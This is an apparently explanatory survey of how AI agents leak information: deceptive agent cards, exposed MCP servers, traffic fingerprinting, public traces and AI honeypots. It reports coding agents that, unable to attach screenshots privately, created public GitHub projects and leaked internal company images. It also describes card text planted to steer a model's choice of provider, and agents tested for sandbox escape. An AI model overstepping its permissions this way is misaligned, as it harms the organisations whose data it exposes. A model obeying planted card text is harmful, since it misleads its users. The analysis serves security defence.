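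Lane counted all cards, including faulty ones, and judged that only 10 of the 65 fully conformed to version 1.0. That figure is doubtful because some of the checks appear to follow the older format. Lane marked cards down for having a field called *supportedInterfaces*, which version 1.0 requires, and for lacking a top-level address, which version 1.0 no longer uses. Some of the failing cards may therefore have been correct. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues kept only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so they probably discarded working cards in the older format, and their count of 310 is likely to be too low.

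Publishers' mistakes are partly excusable because the A2A specification is inconsistent. Its sample card and its list of fields use different names for one of the login fields.

Some companies that publish cards may not intend to use A2A. Lane found several cards that point to MCP servers, including one from the software company Pydantic, and suggests that companies want a standard way to announce what they offer and have picked the best-known format.

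### Cards that deceive their readers

A card can endanger its publisher by revealing too much, or its reader by deceiving the reader's software. The shop can reduce the first danger by shortening its card or restricting access to it. Neither measure protects a shopping agent from a dishonest card, because the card's publisher decides what it contains.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues study deception in agent cards. The model that chooses between providers reads the free text in their cards, so a publisher can write text meant to steer the choice, misdescribe the agent's abilities or evade a security check. This can work before the client has sent the agent any requests.

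Two people independently labelled the 310 cards and agreed on 300 of them, or 96.8%. That sounds better than it is, because most cards are harmless, and two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 83.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.9677 − 0.8351) / (1 − 0.8351) ≈ 0.804

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.804 is still good. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the annotators agreed that 282 cards were benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

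The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description mixed ordinary marketing claims with a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation for such work. A person would probably dismiss this as advertising, but a model might follow it.

The annotators judged only the text of the cards, and a dishonest agent can have an ordinary card. The labels also don't cover the danger to publishers, so the survey can't show how many of the 310 revealed something their operators should have kept private.

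The paper also introduces a detector, SecCard, which checks a card's structure, applies fixed rules to its text and uses a language model to judge its meaning. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, it caught 97.0% of the attacks that the researchers inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards. It did less well on the cards as the researchers found them, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagging 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

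Results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 attack cards, but also 129 of the 282 harmless ones, which would shut out many honest businesses. On a separate set of 260 invented attack cards, nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3%.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a card so that readers can detect tampering. The publisher's software leaves out the signature field and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces. It then computes a signature from the result with a private key. The reader's software puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a field, such as the agent's address.

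A signature is a good defence against an impostor who copies a trusted card and changes only the address, which Ghumare calls shadowing. But the reader's software has to know which key belongs to the real shop, because a fraudster can sign a card with their own key and the signature will be valid. Ghumare describes an unverified card as "a URL a stranger chose for you", and this is also true of a correctly signed card from an unknown company. The signature only shows that nobody altered the card on the way.

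A card can be false even when its publisher is known. If the kitchenware shop signs a card promising refunds within the hour, the signature proves that the shop made the promise, but refunds may still take a week. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the same argument for using signatures alongside a detector. Signing a card also doesn't reduce what it reveals about its owner.

### Tool lists on MCP servers

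An MCP client and server begin by exchanging the protocol versions and features they support. The client can then request the server's tool definitions. The server may also list data sources and ready-made prompts.

A tool list is usually more precise than an agent card. The kitchenware shop's card states that the agent arranges refunds, while the order company's tool list would contain the refund function, with separate parameters for the order number and the amount. The server normally accepts tool calls at the same address where it provides the list, so if it doesn't authenticate callers, an outsider may be able to use the tools as well as read about them.

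A remote MCP server doesn't have to require a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this came about. MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version, in November 2024, had no login requirement for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password.

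Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for logins over the web. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected systems, describes authorisation as optional in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The two descriptions are compatible because MCP sets out how a web server should authorise its callers but lets the operator choose whether to require authorisation.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) blames the defaults more than careless developers. When a server runs on a single computer, the operating system keeps strangers from reaching it. A developer who moves it to the web loses that protection and has to add a login, but common setup tools produce a working server without one.

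Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judge that eight of their ten types of deceptive card manipulation also apply directly to MCP, because models read tool descriptions too.

### Counts of exposed servers

In July 2025 the security company Knostic reported finding 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. It checked a sample by hand, and every server in the sample returned its tool list without a login. Later counts are mostly larger, but they don't measure the same thing.

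| Count | When | How the researchers found servers | Total | Open without any login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Its own scan of the internet | 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses | All, though 1,141 advertised no tools or other features |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Two search engines for internet-connected machines, then a test connection | 7,973 live servers | 3,233 |
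| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026; published August | Eleven sources, including software registries and search engines, then a test connection | 640 servers over four scans | 106 of the 464 found on 21 July |

Censys counted only servers that answered without a login, while Zhou and colleagues also counted servers that required one. The fair comparison is between Censys's 12,520 servers and the 3,233 that Zhou and colleagues found without a login requirement, which makes the gap wider.

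Some of that gap comes from differences in what was counted. Several MCP services can share one network address, and Censys found one address with 177 of them. Censys reached 4,823 of the services it found only by asking for them by name, and a search organised by address could easily miss these. Timing probably also matters. Zhou and colleagues reported one exposed server whose entry in the public vulnerability catalogue has a 2025 number, so at least some of their data must be that old.

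The total at Censys had passed 21,000 by 6 May, eight days after the first count. Censys had started collecting MCP data only on 24 April, and its scanner was still finding servers that already existed, so the two-thirds increase doesn't show how fast the number of servers grew. Comparing 21,000 with Knostic's 1,862 wouldn't give a reliable growth rate for the year either, since the two companies used different methods.

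Padilla's total is small because most candidates didn't answer as MCP servers. The last scan tried 4,110 candidates and confirmed 296. Padilla treats 640 as a lower bound.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla tested 414 of the 640 servers in depth and recorded authentication deficiencies in 380 (91.8%), meaning that they lacked OAuth. At one point the paper calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a key or a token. Padilla reports how many servers required no credential at all for only one scan, on 21 July, when it was 106 of 464 (23%).

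How Padilla chose servers for testing raises the 91.8% further. Servers that returned an authentication error on the test connection never reached the in-depth tests, so the percentage leaves out many well-protected servers and can't be applied to MCP servers in general.

Another of Padilla's figures needs checking. The paper reports 687 tools for running system commands among the 640 servers, all without a login. Censys had also reported 687 services in its "system control" category, from a much larger set of servers. The match may be a coincidence, but Padilla doesn't comment on it.

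All these counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Some may have been only temporarily offline, since Padilla mentions developers' laptops among the likely hosts. *MCPEvol-Bench* measured a much slower decline over twelve weeks.

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger number, 64,611 different MCP servers, collected from published code. That figure shows how much MCP software exists, not how many servers are exposed, and most of the software may never run on a public address.

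### When an open list is not a mistake

Many operators of MCP servers have good reason to let anyone see their tool lists. Censys found 388 services for searching and collecting news, as well as 69 servers named "weather". A public weather service gains nothing by hiding its forecast tool, and requiring a login would discourage the people it is meant to serve.

Other servers list tools but expose little of value. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the servers that required no login, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Censys found about 90 that advertised a tool for running commands on the machine. This would be alarming if the tools worked, but Censys did not try them and notes that some may be dummies or may require a token when called. One server with what looked like a company's database settings and keys was probably a decoy, set up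 to record who accessed it.

Existing automated scanners are not much help in telling these cases apart. They flagged 96.89% of the servers in Chen and colleagues' collection as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

Zhou and colleagues found a server for managing customer relationships that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The open tool list made the server easy to understand, but hiding the list would not have protected the records, because anyone could still have called the tools.

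An operator can usually tell whether exposing a tool list is a mistake by asking whether it meant strangers to use the tools. If so, the list serves as documentation. Otherwise, the operator should restrict access to both the tools and the list.

### Choosing who sees which list

An operator can show its list to everyone, show it only to logged-in callers, or show each caller only the tools that caller may use. It can choose differently for each system. The kitchenware shop wants strangers' shopping agents to find it, so its agent card should be public and short. Only shops under contract with the order company should call its MCP server, so an open tool list there would give outsiders information without bringing in any business.

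Requiring a login before an agent lists its tools keeps out scanners and casual visitors. How much more it achieves depends on how hard it is to get an account. The order company issues credentials by contract, so it knows who has them. The kitchenware shop lets anyone, including a fraudster, open a customer account in a minute.

The login also has to work properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. This probably overstates the problem across all servers, because the researchers couldn't test 316 others whose owners had strict access controls.

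If a server only requires a login, every caller who logs in sees the same list. If a warehouse also used the order company's server, the kitchenware shop and its model would see the warehouse's tool for changing delivery addresses. MCP allows the server to fit the list to the caller's credentials, so that the shop sees only the look-up and refund tools and the warehouse sees only its own. A2A's fuller card can also vary by caller, and the A2A Project notes that registries can return more or less detail depending on who asks.

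Lists fitted to the caller also prevent the kind of error that Uppala measured, in which a model picks a forbidden tool. But they take more work, because the order company has to decide which tools each customer needs and update the rules whenever it adds one. It also has to make sure that no software in between saves the warehouse's list and shows it to the shop. This isn't worth the effort for a server with two harmless tools.

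Hiding a tool doesn't stop a caller from using it, because the caller may guess its name or remember it from a longer, earlier list. A2A therefore requires servers to check authorisation on every operation, and forbids them to reveal to a client the existence of anything it isn't allowed to see. The order company should do the same for tool calls. If it has time only to check calls or to shorten the list, it should check calls.

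## What traffic and public traces reveal without a question being asked

Outsiders can learn about an agent by watching it work, because its calls cross a network and some of its output ends up on public websites. The order company can put its tool list behind a login, and the kitchenware shop can keep its agent card short, but neither step affects what outsiders can learn this way.

### Why encrypted traffic has a pattern

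Encryption hides the contents of a message from everyone but the sender and recipient. The message still travels in packets, and anyone on the network path can record each packet's size, direction and arrival time. These details are more informative for chat services because they usually stream replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. A long word makes a slightly bigger packet than a short one.

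Agents add pauses and bursts to network traffic, because the model must wait for each tool before continuing. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from the coding agent Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic was with the model provider, which ran the search on its own computers. When the agent fetched a specific page, the recording also contained address look-ups and a download from that site. The traffic pattern therefore depends on where a tool runs as well as what it does.

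Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund agent and another company's picture agent run on the same large platform and share a network address. A customer writes to both, and someone on the customer's Wi-Fi network records the traffic. The times and sizes in this example are invented.

| Seconds after the message | Refund agent | Picture agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kB goes out | 1 kB goes out |
| 1–2 | Nothing | Small packets come in |
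| 3 | A short burst comes in | Nothing |
| 4–5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6–9 | Small packets come in | Nothing |
| 15 | Nothing | 2 MB comes in |

The refund agent pauses once for the order look-up and once for the refund, then writes its reply. The picture agent describes the picture, waits for the image tool and delivers a large file. An observer who knew the platform had only these two agents could easily tell them apart. Without that knowledge, the observer would know only that one customer received text and another received a large file, which might be a picture, a report or a recording.

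The observer would also learn nothing about the £100 limit, because an approved refund of £38 and a rejected one of £140 both involve a call, a short answer and a few sentences of reply.

### Earlier attacks on chatbots

In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that an eavesdropper could reconstruct parts of a chatbot's replies from token lengths. Providers responded by sending several tokens together and padding packets to standard sizes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, consider these measures largely effective against text reconstruction.

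Topics turned out to be harder to hide than words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise the topic of a user's message from the size and timing of the packets in the reply, and tested them on 28 models. They assumed that there would be 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For many of the models, every conversation the program flagged as being about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, was about that topic, but the program found only 5% to 20% of all the conversations on it.

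Those results involve two measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 100%, and recall is the share of real cases that the program finds. The F1 score combines them in a way that stays low unless both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An attack with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 score of about 0.33. A police force looking for a few cases it can be sure of might still find that attack useful, so a low F1 score doesn't always mean that an attack is harmless.

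### Recognising an agent on a shared platform

Zhang, Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to agents in a system called AgentPrint. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build and share, skipping any that used no tools or other special capabilities. Automated browsers on three rented machines in Singapore sent the GPTs varied requests while the researchers recorded the traffic, yielding 7,311 recordings.

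AgentPrint identified the agent with an average F1 score of 0.866 when the observer could see everything the user's browser loaded, including material from other companies' sites. The score was 0.824 when the observer could see only the traffic between the user and the platform. Agents that relied on an unusual outside service were the easiest to recognise, while those that mostly wrote text tended to be confused with one another.

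AgentPrint also sorted conversations into five kinds of behaviour, including calls to outside services, image generation and plain text. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. Either would be a good result, but knowing that an agent called an outside service doesn't reveal which tool it used.

To get such results, an observer needs a place on the network path, such as the same Wi-Fi network or a job at the internet provider. The observer also needs a list of candidate agents and labelled recordings of each one's traffic. Although watching the victim is passive, making those recordings means using the agents beforehand, which would be much harder with an agent that only a company's own staff can use. AgentPrint also assumed in its tests that the user talked to one agent at a time and did nothing else online, which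 makes the traffic cleaner than it would be in most homes.

The researchers then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. The correct category was among the program's top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations suited to language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real people. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those people only reported in a survey which agents they would use. Their traffic was not recorded, and the researchers simulated the identification errors. In addition, 33 of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers, so always guessing those three categories would have been right for 67.3%. The simulated result is better evidence, since the same approach would have been right for only about 52% of those users.

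### Models and teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger benchmark in September, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, from fixing software bugs to analysing contracts. The paper reports 2,838 of these team runs in its abstract, but 3,970 with usable recordings in its methods section.

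The accuracy figures also vary within the paper.

| What the observer infers | By guessing | In the abstract | In the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is running | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six kinds of request the user made | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team is doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |

The detailed figure for models comes from a smaller analysis with one recording per prompt, which probably explains the small gap. The other gaps have no obvious explanation, and the lower figures seem safer to quote because the paper shows how they were derived. The last row has two results, one for teams in which all the agents talked to each other and one for teams coordinated by a central planner.

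All the figures are far above chance, but the setting favoured the observer. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, despite the word "cloud" in the paper's title, so the traffic had none of the irregular delays of the public internet. All the agents in the teams used the same 3-billion-parameter model.

Someone watching traffic on the shop's side of the network could use this kind of analysis to work out which model the shop rents. The fingerprint seems to reflect the whole system, not just the model's basic design, since two models built on the same foundation but trained differently were still easy to tell apart. Knowing the model could help an attacker choose attacks that already work on it, though Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test this.

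### When the target is not on the list

In most of these tests, every recording belonged to one of the candidates, so the program only had to pick the closest match. Adding candidates makes this harder because some of them will look alike. When Pouryousef and colleagues increased the number of models from five to twenty, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. With a simpler set of measurements, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%.

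If the target may not be on the list, a program that always picks the closest match will misidentify every unlisted target. It needs a "none of these" option and a threshold for using it. A stricter threshold accepts fewer unlisted targets but rejects more real matches.

When the researchers added 428 recordings of 166 other agents, AgentPrint's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848 with all the browser's traffic and from 0.824 to 0.812 with the platform's traffic alone. But the added recordings made up less than 6% of the total, and the GPT store contained 755,297 agents in October 2024. The 50 test agents were very popular, so an observer would encounter them fairly often, but someone looking for one small shop's agent would have to distinguish it from a great many unfamiliar agents.

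Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations on the platform are with the kitchenware agent. An observer's program recognises 45 of them, but also mistakes 2% of the other 9,950 for the same agent. That makes 199 false matches, so only 45 of the 244 matches, or 18%, are correct. A program that does very well in a test with 50 known agents could easily perform this badly in practice.

Fingerprints also go out of date. In the benchmark, programs that learned from teams arranged one way identified the task 83% of the time in teams with the same arrangement, but only 52% of the time in teams with the other. An operator that adds a tool or rearranges its agents for ordinary business reasons may therefore make an observer's training examples outdated.

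### How much traffic shows about tools

The ANT study comes closest to testing whether traffic reveals which tools an agent is using. Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks and matched the traffic to the agents' logs. A language model labelled each step, and the researchers sorted the labels into 47 groups, such as searching, fetching a web page and writing code. They then tested existing traffic-analysis methods, most of them developed to recognise websites.

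The best of 13 methods correctly identified which of five broad scenarios a run belonged to 72.7% of the time. For individual steps, eight methods were correct between 35.5% and 46.2% of the time. The ten most frequent groups of steps accounted for more than 91% of the correct answers. The methods often confused searching with fetching a page. An attacker would usually be more interested in a rare step, such as a payment or a deletion, than in another search.

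These figures may be too low for a real attack because the researchers removed network addresses from the data. A real observer who saw an agent contact a payment company would learn more from the address than from any traffic pattern. The figures may also be too high, since the programs had trained on other runs of the same 20 tasks.

Traffic shows even less about intent. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. One method had that same accuracy and found only three of the malicious runs. Four others caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve a lot of unusual network activity. They caught none of the runs in which an agent tried to escape its sandbox, and none in which it wrote malicious code, since writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other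 code.

Sometimes an observer can't be sure that a program is an agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how companies can find agents that staff run without approval. They compared agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs talking to an ordinary service instead of a language model. Two detection rules that used only the structure of processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent, even though the rules ran on the computer itself and had more information than a network observer would. The model provider's address usually shows whether a program is an agent, but an agent can reach its model through a shared delivery network or a relay with an uninformative name. If the model runs on the same computer, there is no outside traffic to it.

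Someone who can read the tool calls, such as the order company in the refund example, can easily identify the tools, because each call contains the tool's name and the values the model fills in. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, tested what such an observer could infer about users, with 1,000 invented user profiles and real MCP tools from 25 servers. Language models inferred users' attributes correctly in 26.25% of cases, compared with 17.97% by educated guessing. The gain is modest for an observer with so much access, though it grew when the observer could link several sessions.

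### Padding, batching and delay

Providers can make traffic less informative by adding random text to each packet (padding), sending several tokens at a time (batching), or sending fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three, and each weakened their attack but none stopped it. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, padding reduced the attack's score by only about 4.5 points on a measure where 100 is perfect. Batching worked very well for some models but barely helped with others, such as GPT-4o-mini. It also makes replies appear in bursts instead of word by word. Sending fake packets used up to three times as much bandwidth.

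Microsoft, whose researchers discovered the attack, began telling other providers about it in June 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced defences by that November. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack 'Whisper Leak' Exposes Encrypted Communications* reported that some other companies' models remained unprotected.

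OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure padded each piece of a streamed reply with a field of random text, and Mistral did something similar. Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk* reports that tests showed Azure's version reduced the risk enough that the attack was no longer practical. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of 4.5 points in the experiment. Azure may have used more padding than the experiment did, or Microsoft, which was judging a fix to its own product, may have had a different idea of a practical attack.

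Padding does little to hide the pattern of an agent's work. If the picture agent takes twelve seconds to make a picture, an eavesdropper can see the pause whatever the size of the packets around it. Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measurement of size from their analysis of agent teams and could still identify the task in 54.0% of runs with one arrangement and 58.7% with the other. The time a model takes can also reveal information. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. How often the guesses are right depends on the text, which leaves a pattern an eavesdropper can use.

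A provider could hide pauses by making every reply take the same time, but then a customer asking about opening hours would wait as long as one asking for a picture. It could also fill the pauses with fake packets, which would use extra bandwidth, as McDonald and Bar Or measured. Zhang, Deng and colleagues made only an initial analysis of such defences for agents and describe a full evaluation as an open problem.

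Most small operators have little reason to pay for these defences. If the kitchenware agent runs on the shop's own website, the network address already shows which agent the customer is using. An observer learns most from fingerprinting on platforms where thousands of agents share an address, and there the platform has to provide the defence.

### Files, links and shared conversations

Public traces are easier to use than traffic, since anyone can read them from anywhere. Many come from software development, including the configuration files that MITRE warns about. Canale and Soulis point out that many agents read such a file in the project they are working on, and that it can list the MCP servers the agent should use. If the developer publishes the project, the file is usually published too. Canale and Soulis also cite a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that 22.2% to 28.7%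 used coding agents.

Such a file shows an agent's instructed capabilities more reliably than the agent's own description, because software reads it and a mistake would stop the tool from working. But it may be an old copy or an unused example, and it doesn't normally show what the agent's credentials allow.

Companies that put an agent on their website often embed it from an outside platform, and commercial services index the resulting links between sites and platforms. In one such index, Zenity Labs found about 5,000 demonstration pages for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, though some of those agents may have been trials that no longer worked. Search engines have also indexed conversations that users of ChatGPT and Claude had shared through a link. If a user asked an agent about its tools and shared the answer this way, an attacker can read it without querying the agent.

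### Screenshots that agents published

*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes the largest known set of accidental traces. The set contains more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, all openly available on GitHub. They included a utility company's billing records and a financial firm's screen for a withdrawal by a named client.

Developers asked coding agents to change how a program looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. People can attach images to a review on GitHub's website, but the agents worked through text commands, which offered no way to do this in a private project, so some agents created a second, public project and put the images there.

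Glow reproduced this with Claude Code in a laboratory, using a private version of Minesweeper. The agent wrote in its reasoning that images stored in the private project would appear broken to reviewers, and it created a public project for them. At one software company, more than a dozen agents had adopted the workaround as standard procedure within a week. They published over a thousand images and recordings, along with summaries of unreleased features.

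Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, attributes all the images to agents, as did Glow's own title. But in about a third of the organisations, developers were using a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow reports that agents found and used this tool at several large organisations, but people elsewhere may have run it themselves. The count also comes only from Glow, which sells security for AI on employees' computers.

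The screenshots mostly reveal a company's software and customers, but they also reveal what an agent was able to do. An agent that published an image must have had credentials to create a public project and upload files. An outsider who asks an agent about its permissions gets only a description, whereas a published image is evidence that the surrounding software let the agent act. That evidence covers only that day and that account, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether the agent or the developer uploaded the image, since both use the developer's name.

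Companies had trouble noticing the leak because it was mostly outside their own accounts. In 93% of cases, the images were in a project that an employee had created under a personal username. Glow recommends checking the personal accounts of current and former developers, and warns that automated scanners read text but not pictures. A company can also prevent such leaks by giving coding agents credentials that can't create public projects. An agent would then have to report that it couldn't attach the screenshots, which is inconvenient but much less harmful than a leak.

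### Agents that identify themselves to websites

An agent's operator can deliberately leave a trace by naming the agent in the user-agent header, a short label that browsers and other programs normally send to identify the software when they request a web page. Nothing prevents false labels, so a fraudster can label a scraper as a well-known shopping agent, and an operator can label an agent as an ordinary browser.

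A signed request is much harder to fake. The agent's software signs parts of every request, using the same kind of keys as a signed agent card. The signed parts usually include the time, so that nobody can reuse an old signature for long. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in 2024, is a general standard for signing web requests this way.

A valid signature shows the kitchenware shop which operator's agent is visiting, if the shop knows whose key made it. Encryption hides the signature from eavesdroppers on the network. The signature doesn't show which tools the agent has or what its user has allowed it to spend. The shop can learn a little more from the visit itself. If the agent fills in the returns form, for instance, it must have some way of submitting forms.

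When an agent identifies itself, dishonest websites can recognise it as easily as honest ones can. A dishonest site could show planted instructions only to agents that identify themselves, so a person who checked the page would see nothing wrong. Staying anonymous is only a partial defence, since a site may also recognise an agent by how it moves through the pages. The shopping agent's operator would do better to identify the agent to the shops it buys from, and to have its software ask the user before any payment, whatever instructions the model has read on a web page.

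## What decoy systems show about who is looking

The kitchenware shop can recognise an honest shopping agent by its signature, but a visitor who means harm has no reason to sign anything. Security researchers study such visitors with honeypots, decoy systems that record who contacts them and how. Since 2025, several companies and one university have published results from honeypots that imitate AI software. These recorded a great deal of automated searching, mostly for servers that will run a language model at someone else's expense, but very little about people who question a deployed agent in order to attack it.

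### Contact without intent

Suppose the order company put a fake copy of its MCP server on the internet. The log might show that a machine connected at three in the morning, requested the tool list and left. It would include the machine's network address, its exact requests and the label it sent to identify itself. It wouldn't show who was using the machine, or whether they meant harm or, like Censys, were only indexing the internet. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) treat every contact with their own decoys as suspicious because nobody had a legitimate use for them, but they note that some contacts weren't malicious, since research scanners and indexers contact everything.

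A honeypot also attracts only certain kinds of visitor. A fake MCP server records nothing about someone who questions the shop's chat agent. No decoy records someone who watches network traffic or reads a configuration file on GitHub. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* notes that attackers can misuse a decoy that is too permissive, while researchers learn almost nothing from an obvious fake.

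A decoy's design also affects how many requests it records. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computers. Two gave fixed replies, and two adapted to what a visitor had already done. Each kind received requests from about 1,800 addresses, but the fixed decoys recorded 203,303 requests and the adaptive ones 87,584.

The most careful attackers may be missing from all these records. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of an AI agent built for penetration testing. The agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included a list of telltale signs, and in 19% without it.

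### Two addresses and 88% of the sessions

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise is a security company that monitors internet scanning. Most of the sessions belong to one campaign, which began on 28 December. Over eleven days, two addresses checked at least 73 model endpoints, the points at which software can reach a particular model. They sent greetings and simple trivia questions, probably to find out which models would answer without setting off an alarm. One address produced 49,955 sessions and the other 30,514:

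(49,955 + 30,514) / 91,403 = 80,469 / 91,403 ≈ 0.88

Two machines produced about seven-eighths of the sessions GreyNoise reported. All other visitors produced the remaining 10,934 over the whole period. Excluding the two machines would therefore remove most of the sessions but at most two attackers.

GreyNoise also doesn't define a session. Its counts for the campaign's five listed prompts add up to 88,570, 8,101 more than the number of sessions in the campaign. Either some sessions contained several prompts or the list includes prompts from other visitors.

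Counting addresses instead can overstate the number of attackers. A second campaign in the same data tried to make the decoys connect to outside machines, which would confirm a security flaw. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint. GreyNoise concludes that they shared a tool, probably a publicly available scanner. The addresses could therefore belong to one team or to several people using the same program.

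Other decoys recorded similarly uneven traffic. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, imitated the gateway of Clawdbot, the personal agent whose exposed control panels appear in MITRE's case study. Seven addresses sent nearly all the traffic, and one of them sent 67% of it. Zenity Labs ran decoys of four products and recorded about 60,000 checks of whether a server was running and what version it ran. It also describes one address that sent the same greeting 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another that sent about 23,000 requests. If the greetings are among the 60,000 checks, as seems likely, these two addresses sent nearly three quarters of those checks.

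The newest study, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), reports on 14 decoys that recorded contact from far more addresses than the others. It is by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to businesses that provide access to AI models.

| Study | What the decoys imitated | When | What they recorded | Busiest sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses, 88% |
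| Fogel and Cohen | Clawdbot's gateway | January 2026 | Total not given | One address, 67% |
| Zenity Labs | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe, OpenClaw | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 simple checks and 31,000 requests for lists of models | Two addresses, about 44,000 requests |
| Elzer and colleagues | Ollama | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | One address, 63,690 requests (22%) |
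| Lenhard | LiteLLM, vLLM, Ollama | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses | Not given |

The typical visitor did very little. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, the median address sent two requests to a fixed decoy or three to an adaptive one. About 79% of the requests in that study, and 76.5% of those Lenhard recorded, only checked which models a server had, what version it ran or whether it was working. Only about 6% of the addresses Lenhard recorded asked a model to generate anything.

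Growth figures need the same caution. Amazon's honeypot network recorded about 689,000 attempts to exploit AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to 林 (2026), *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* ("AWS decoy test: AI agent fires off 94 intrusion commands in under 13 minutes"). A few busy machines could account for much of this ninefold increase.

### MCP decoys, from quiet to busy

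GreyNoise also ran MCP decoys and had published the results by early November 2025. One was open to everyone, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's server with a key deliberately left exposed. Visitors found all of them within days, but GreyNoise saw only the routine scans that every machine on the internet receives, and no attacks specific to MCP. It described MCP servers as "being noticed, but not pursued — yet". The blogger mbgsec points out in *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) that the decoys didn't cover MCP server code published on GitHub.

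Interest in MCP servers seems to have grown within a few months. Cohen and Fogel, of the security company Pillar, report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) that searches for these servers made up 60% of the attack traffic on their decoy by late January 2026.

In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, published *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026), a diary covering 14 days of logs from an ordinary server rather than a decoy. The server hosted a few quiet websites and ran no MCP server, language model or AI assistant, yet it received about 200 requests looking for such things. Machines at 49 addresses opened a correctly formed MCP conversation and waited for an answer, so whoever wrote their software knew the protocol. Others looked for configuration and credential files that coding assistants such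 as Claude and Cursor keep, and that a developer might have published by mistake. Two hundred requests in two weeks is a small share of the scanning any server receives, but nothing on this one was designed to attract them, so they are good evidence that the searching is widespread.

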